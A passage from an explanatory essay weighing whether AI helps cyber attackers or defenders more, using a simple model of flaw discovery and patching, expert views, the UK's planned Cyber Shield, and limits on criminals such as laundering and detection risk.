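Defenders can use the same tools as attackers, and have done so before. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes that programs such as Metasploit, which automated parts of hacking, caused similar worries in the 2000s. Attackers adopted them, but so did defenders, who used them to test their own systems. The commentary predicts that AI will leave some organisations exposed until defenders catch up.

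A simple invented model shows why the danger could rise and then fall. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find the same share of them. Attackers can use a flaw if they have found it and the victim hasn't installed a fix.

| Share of flaws that each side finds | Usable flaws if victims install every fix | Usable flaws if they install half |
|---|---|---|
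| 20% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 5.0 |

Better AI makes things worse at first and then much better if organisations install every fix, but it keeps making things worse if they install only half. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether organisations can install fixes as fast as AI finds flaws, and both sides could be right about different organisations.

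The two sides will also tend to find the same flaws if they use similar language models, which helps whoever looks first. Software makers with early access to the best closed models may therefore have an advantage, but this helps Veldhoek little because it is slow to install updates.

Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, has argued that harm in cyberspace has so far stopped short of catastrophe partly because people can normally use advanced code for good as well as bad. He thinks AI may upset this balance, and he worries most that powerful tools are becoming available to new attackers, according to Computer Weekly. The British government plans to respond with a system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses in public networks and critical infrastructure (The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*). The NCSC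 evidently doesn't expect the attackers' advantage to be permanent, although Chismon says defenders can't yet rely on agentic defence.

### Limits on what attackers can do with access

Criminals' income may grow more slowly than the number of break-ins. In the earlier example, AI raised the number of successful attacks from 50 to 180. If the gangs have only enough negotiators and money launderers to collect from 60 victims, their income grows by a fifth at most, assuming the same average payment. The gang that was too busy to collect a ransom in October seems to have reached such a limit. The other 120 victims would still have to pay for repairs, so total harm would grow faster than the criminals' profits.

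AI will probably ease attackers' labour constraints first, as it already did in the extortion case Anthropic reported in 2025. Attackers still need accomplices to move stolen money, as Herley argued. Those who alter a company's own payments, as in India, avoid part of this problem. Spies don't need to move money because they want the stolen files themselves.

Detection also limits attackers. If each attempt has a 1% chance of giving investigators a usable lead, a group that makes ten attempts a year has about a 10% chance of leaving one, and a group that makes 30 has about a 26% chance. Whether a lead results in an arrest depends mostly on where the group's members live.

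### What would favour each side

In February 2026, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, said that its incident responders had seen little evidence of AI carrying out attacks. He expected its use to show up as faster, more competent attackers (NCC Group's *International AI Safety Report* (2026)). The cases from later in the year fit that description. They show that attackers are using AI agents, but not whether attackers are improving faster than defenders.

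The success rate would be a better guide. If volume rises 4.5 times, defenders have to cut the success rate from 5% to about 1.1% to keep the number of break-ins at 50. If the rate stayed above that, attackers would be gaining. Microsoft and other large cloud companies could measure the success rate of attacks on their own customers.

Who the victims are also matters. If break-ins increase mainly at companies like Veldhoek, defenders can still say that the tools to stop them exist. A similar increase at organisations like the water utility, which install fixes within hours and have staff watching day and night, would be much stronger evidence that attackers have the advantage.

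Horne said that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in a single month. This could mean that defenders are using up the supply of flaws, or that the supply is far larger than anyone thought. If better models search the same code next year and find far fewer flaws, that would favour the defenders.
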